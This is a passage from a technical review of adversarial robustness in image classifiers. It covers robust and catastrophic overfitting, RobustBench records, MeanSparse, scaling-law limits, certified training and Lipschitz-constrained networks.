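This was possible because nearly every MNIST pixel is close to black or white, so a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 separates ink from background, and an attacker can't push many pixels across it. The network's accuracy drops sharply when ε rises just above the 0.3 used in training, as one would expect if the steps lie just outside the balls.

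Thresholds alone were not enough to make a network robust. Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand and trained it without attacks, but a simple attack fooled it on every test image. Schmidt and colleagues had more success with their fixed layer, at least at ε = 0.1.

The thresholds also complicate testing against other kinds of attack. The gradient at a black pixel is zero, so a gradient-based attack gets no signal that brightening the pixel by 0.5 would change the output. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found that MNIST networks with such filters are often susceptible to gradient-free attacks, although the number of filters did not predict how susceptible they were. The network's output really is flat within the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3, but a large ℓ2 change can alter a few pixels by much more than 0.3, so claims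 that the same network resists such changes need to be tested with gradient-free attacks.

The failure of thermometer encoding showed that no comparably simple solution exists for photographs, where many pixels lie close to any fixed threshold. A useful step would have to act on a feature the network computes from many pixels, such as the presence of a wheel, and the network would first have to compute that feature robustly.

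### Networks too small to learn

Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 hidden units, and kept doubling its size. When they trained small versions on multi-step attacks with ε = 0.3, the networks predicted the same class for every image, although they could learn to classify clean digits accurately.

A network that gives every image the same label can't be attacked, but it classifies only about 11% of MNIST digits correctly. Mądry and colleagues concluded that robust boundaries are more complicated than ordinary ones and need more capacity. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* disputes this, arguing that spare capacity harms robustness and that their large network left 29 of its 32 first-layer filters unused. But the later layers used more of their weights, so the objection applies mainly to the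 first layer.

The failure could also come from optimisation. The smallest network had two first-layer filters, enough for a complete step, though its later layers may have been too small to use it. The formula for linear classifiers suggests how training can get stuck. Under attack, putting a small weight on a pixel lowers the loss only if the pixel's average evidence for the correct class exceeds ε. If no pixel meets this condition, the loss is lowest when all the weights are zero. A neural network may have much better solutions, but gradient descent won't reach them if every small step away from a constant answer raises the loss. Shah and colleagues saw the same failure on artificial data for which they knew the networks could represent a robust solution.

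On CIFAR-10, extra capacity mostly improved clean accuracy. In networks trained on multi-step attacks, making the layers ten times as wide raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised accuracy under the 20-step attack only from 43.7% to 45.8%. The wider network also fitted its attacked training images better, but most of that improvement did not carry over to attacked test images.

### Robustness that does not carry over to new images

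*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that long training makes this worse. Ordinary networks usually improve or hold steady on test images as training continues. In adversarial training, however, robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and then fell, while the loss on attacked training images kept improving. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. The table converts their error rates for ℓ∞ attacks into accuracies.

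| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

They used the test images to pick the best point in training, which makes the results in the third column look slightly better than they should. The final ImageNet figure also varied a lot between the last few passes through the data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reproduced the rise and fall with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

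Stopping training early was enough to match most of the algorithms proposed since 2017. For example, TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, but Mądry and colleagues' original method reached 56.8% when stopped at the right time. Penalties on large weights, standard ways of varying the training images and larger networks did not do better than early stopping. Training with additional unlabelled images was the only alternative that sometimes did.

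The final weights had a lower training loss than the earlier ones, so a more powerful optimiser would not fix robust overfitting and might cause it sooner. The network learns to classify points in the balls around its training images correctly without learning which classes the balls around other images belong to.

### Defeating only the one-step attack

A network can also do well on the training objective without becoming robust, even around the training images. Training with a ten-step attack takes roughly ten times as much computation per training step, so many researchers have returned to one-step attacks. Training with these often leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to almost zero within a few passes through the data while accuracy under the one-step attack rises. The 95.1% and 0.0% in Mądry and colleagues' table fit this pattern.

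The network does this by bending its score inside the ε-ball. Suppose a positive score means a correct classification, and the score is 2 at an image, falls to −1 halfway to the edge of the ball and climbs back to 2 at the edge. The one-step attack follows the slope at the image and jumps straight to the edge, where the network is still correct. An attack with smaller steps finds the mistake in the middle. With ε = 8/255, the score must fall and rise by about 190 per unit of distance. Gradient descent can therefore produce very sharp changes when they lower the loss, but here it puts them inside the ball instead of between the classes.

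Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the patterns they had added to CIFAR-10 images could cause this collapse. With ε = 4/255 or 6/255, one-step training did not collapse on the original images, but it did on images with added patterns about as strong as the attack. Much weaker or much stronger patterns did not cause collapse. They argue that the collapse is a shortcut that lets the network rely on the easy patterns alone, instead of combining them with the photographs as a robust network must. They reproduced the collapse on other datasets and with larger networks.

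Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse almost batch by batch in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the data. Over the 100 batches that contained most of the drop, it fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The directions of the one-step and multi-step attacks had been diverging for 200 to 300 batches beforehand, as one would expect if the loss was starting to curve within the ball. A weak three-step attack did not detect the collapse and gave a robust accuracy of 86%.

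Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and this averaged network stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% to 77% of the robust accuracy. The one-step loss is nearly the same for a robust network and a collapsed one, so it does little to steer gradient descent back to the robust weights. The weakness lies in the attack used in the training objective rather than in the optimiser.

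Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops. It works when added to a training method that penalises differences between the scores for clean and attacked images. Half of that method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of the four runs with resets did, and those four averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Resets did not work for plain one-step training, because the average weights eventually drift there too.

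Other remedies change the attack. *SORA* (2026) groups many of them into methods that add random noise and methods that adapt the attack's step size. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) instead adapts the norm that limits the attack, which takes 1.02 times the computation of plain one-step training. With a noisy start and a penalty for inconsistent outputs, this method reaches 49.62% on CIFAR-10. Catastrophic overfitting is therefore largely avoidable, but avoiding it only brings one-step training to about the level of multi-step training on the same data.

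### The best results so far

Larger networks trained on far more images score much higher. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of RobustBench entries with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The last column of the table gives the records reported in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024).

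| Dataset and ε | Networks | Average clean accuracy | Average shortfall in clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 53.4% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 32.1% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 46.7% | 62.12% |

The CIFAR-10 network that holds the robustness record classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. It was still the most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, two years after its release.

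MeanSparse adds small flat regions to a network after adversarial training. After each activation function, it replaces feature values within a set threshold of that feature's average with the average itself. If the average is 2 and the threshold is 0.1, 2.05 becomes 2, while 2.3 stays as it is. Attacks often work by shifting many features slightly, so this blocks part of their effect. MeanSparse raised the robust accuracy of the previous CIFAR-10 record holder from 73.71% to 75.28%.

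This is evidence that steps inside a network can improve robustness on photographs, but the gain is small, and the history of defences with jumps is a reason for caution. The gain holds under AutoAttack, which makes pure gradient masking less likely but doesn't rule it out, because AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks. Almost all of the network's robustness comes from its earlier adversarial training.

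*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses image generators both to produce up to 50 million synthetic training images and to provide features that guide the classifier. Adding the features improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though the number of synthetic images still mattered.

### A predicted ceiling of 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more computing power could take adversarial training. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted the loss under attack with a formula that, for perfectly realistic images, reduces to

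L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Less realistic images raise both B and E.

According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A 79-million-parameter network trained on more images with the same amount of computation beat that 267-million-parameter network by about one percentage point. A larger training run reached 73.71%, the record that MeanSparse later improved.

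The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record run. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that scaling up current methods is impractical.

To find out where the ceiling comes from, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. On average, they classified about 64% correctly. Assuming people would also get the other 7,371 images right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. Some appeared to show a different class and fooled most of the people in the same way as the network. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human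 figure to 96.46%.

The match between the two 90% figures is suggestive but not strong evidence of a common cause. The human study involved only three people, all on the research team. They saw images designed to fool one network, and images designed to fool a different network would have given a different human score. The ceiling is extrapolated far beyond any existing network.

The invalid images weaken the benchmark's assumption that every point in the ε-ball around an image of a horse still looks like a horse. A fully robust classifier is still possible, because CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far enough apart that some function gives the original label throughout every ball. But that function would have to label some images differently from how people would, and other examples give a network little basis for learning those differences.

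Later results are consistent with the prediction of slow progress. Between 2024 and mid-2026, the CIFAR-10 record rose by only 1.57 points, and that gain came from altering a trained network rather than from more computation. The ceiling remains untested because the best network is still almost 15 points below it.

### Training for a guarantee

An attack can miss the worst point in the ball, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound. It calculates a range for each class's score over the whole ball, then computes the usual loss using the bottom of the correct class's range and the top of every other class's range. If the correct class still has the highest score, no attack within the ball can succeed.

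Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to calculate these ranges, but it often makes them far too wide. Tighter methods track how each unit depends on earlier ones. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional network on MNIST with five methods, using ε = 0.3, and found that, surprisingly, the tighter methods produced worse networks. The tightness score in the table reflects how many images each method can certify on an ordinary network.

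| Method | Tightness | Loss changes without jumps | Low sensitivity to weights | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

hBox is provably tighter than interval arithmetic, so it certifies every image that interval arithmetic certifies on the same network. The weights found by interval training would therefore score at least as well under hBox. Yet training with hBox found worse weights, and the difference was much larger on a fully connected network, 57.0% against 74.0%. The network could represent a better solution, but gradient descent did not find it. Few experiments on real images separate the limits of representation from those of optimisation so clearly.

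Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure to two properties of the loss, one of which is that it can jump as the weights change. Suppose a unit receives x + w, where w is a weight and the attacker can choose any x between −1 and 1, and the network outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest possible output is 1. CROWN replaces the ReLU with a straight line below it, which depends on the range of the unit's input. When w is just below 0, CROWN uses the constant 0 and gives the correct bound of 1. When w is just above 0, it uses the line x + w, and the bound drops to almost 0. The bound's slope is zero just before the jump, so the gradient gives no information about the drop. Hard steps inside a network cause the same difficulty.

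The loss can also be overly sensitive to the weights, which can give it many poor local optima. DeepZ bounds a ReLU whose input lies between l and u using lines with a slope of u/(u − l), and these fractions compound from layer to layer. As the first layer's weights move along a straight line, interval bounds change piecewise linearly, while DeepZ's bounds for a network with three layers of 100 units can be ratios of polynomials of degree up to 60,000.

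They tested the effect of jumps separately by loosening interval arithmetic. Widening each range by a fixed amount before every ReLU gave a certified accuracy of 80.0%, while a variant with tighter ranges but very frequent jumps reached only 57.0%. With few jumps, the tighter variant reached 81.8%, slightly better than fixed widening, so jumps don't always matter more than tightness. With the loosest ranges they tried, four of the six versions of interval arithmetic fell to 11.3%, about what a network would score by always giving the same answer.

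On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, training with interval arithmetic certified 29.0% of images, while the tighter methods certified between 20.0% and 24.3%. Redesigning the tighter methods to remove one weakness usually introduced another, and none of the redesigned methods beat interval arithmetic, although training schemes that combine two methods sometimes do.

### Limiting the slope

Networks with a built-in limit on their slope avoid these calculations. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that such a network certifies its own answer at the cost of a single ordinary evaluation. For ℓ2 changes, the certified radius is

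(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·K)

where K is the network's Lipschitz constant. If K is 1 and the winning class leads by 0.2, no change smaller than 0.14, or 36/255, can alter the answer. The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

These networks are trained to produce a ramp instead of a step. Their certificates are largest when the score's slope is exactly 1, so that the score equals the distance to the boundary. Training then has to produce large leads without steep slopes, which lowers accuracy.

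*LipNeXt* (2026) scales the approach up to billions of parameters. On CIFAR-10, it improves on earlier networks in clean accuracy and in certified accuracy at all but the largest of the standard radii. At that radius, 108/255 (0.42), the highest certified accuracy in its comparison is 49.0%, from a 2022 network called AOL. The 20 networks that Bunzel examined for ℓ2 attacks averaged 76.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at a larger radius of 0.5. Loose certificates can't account for the whole difference, because AOL classifies only 71.6% of clean images correctly. The limit on the slope, or the difficulty of training under it, makes the network itself less accurate.

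Extra training images and still larger networks have not closed the gap. Scaling LipNeXt further with the additional data continued to raise its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy.
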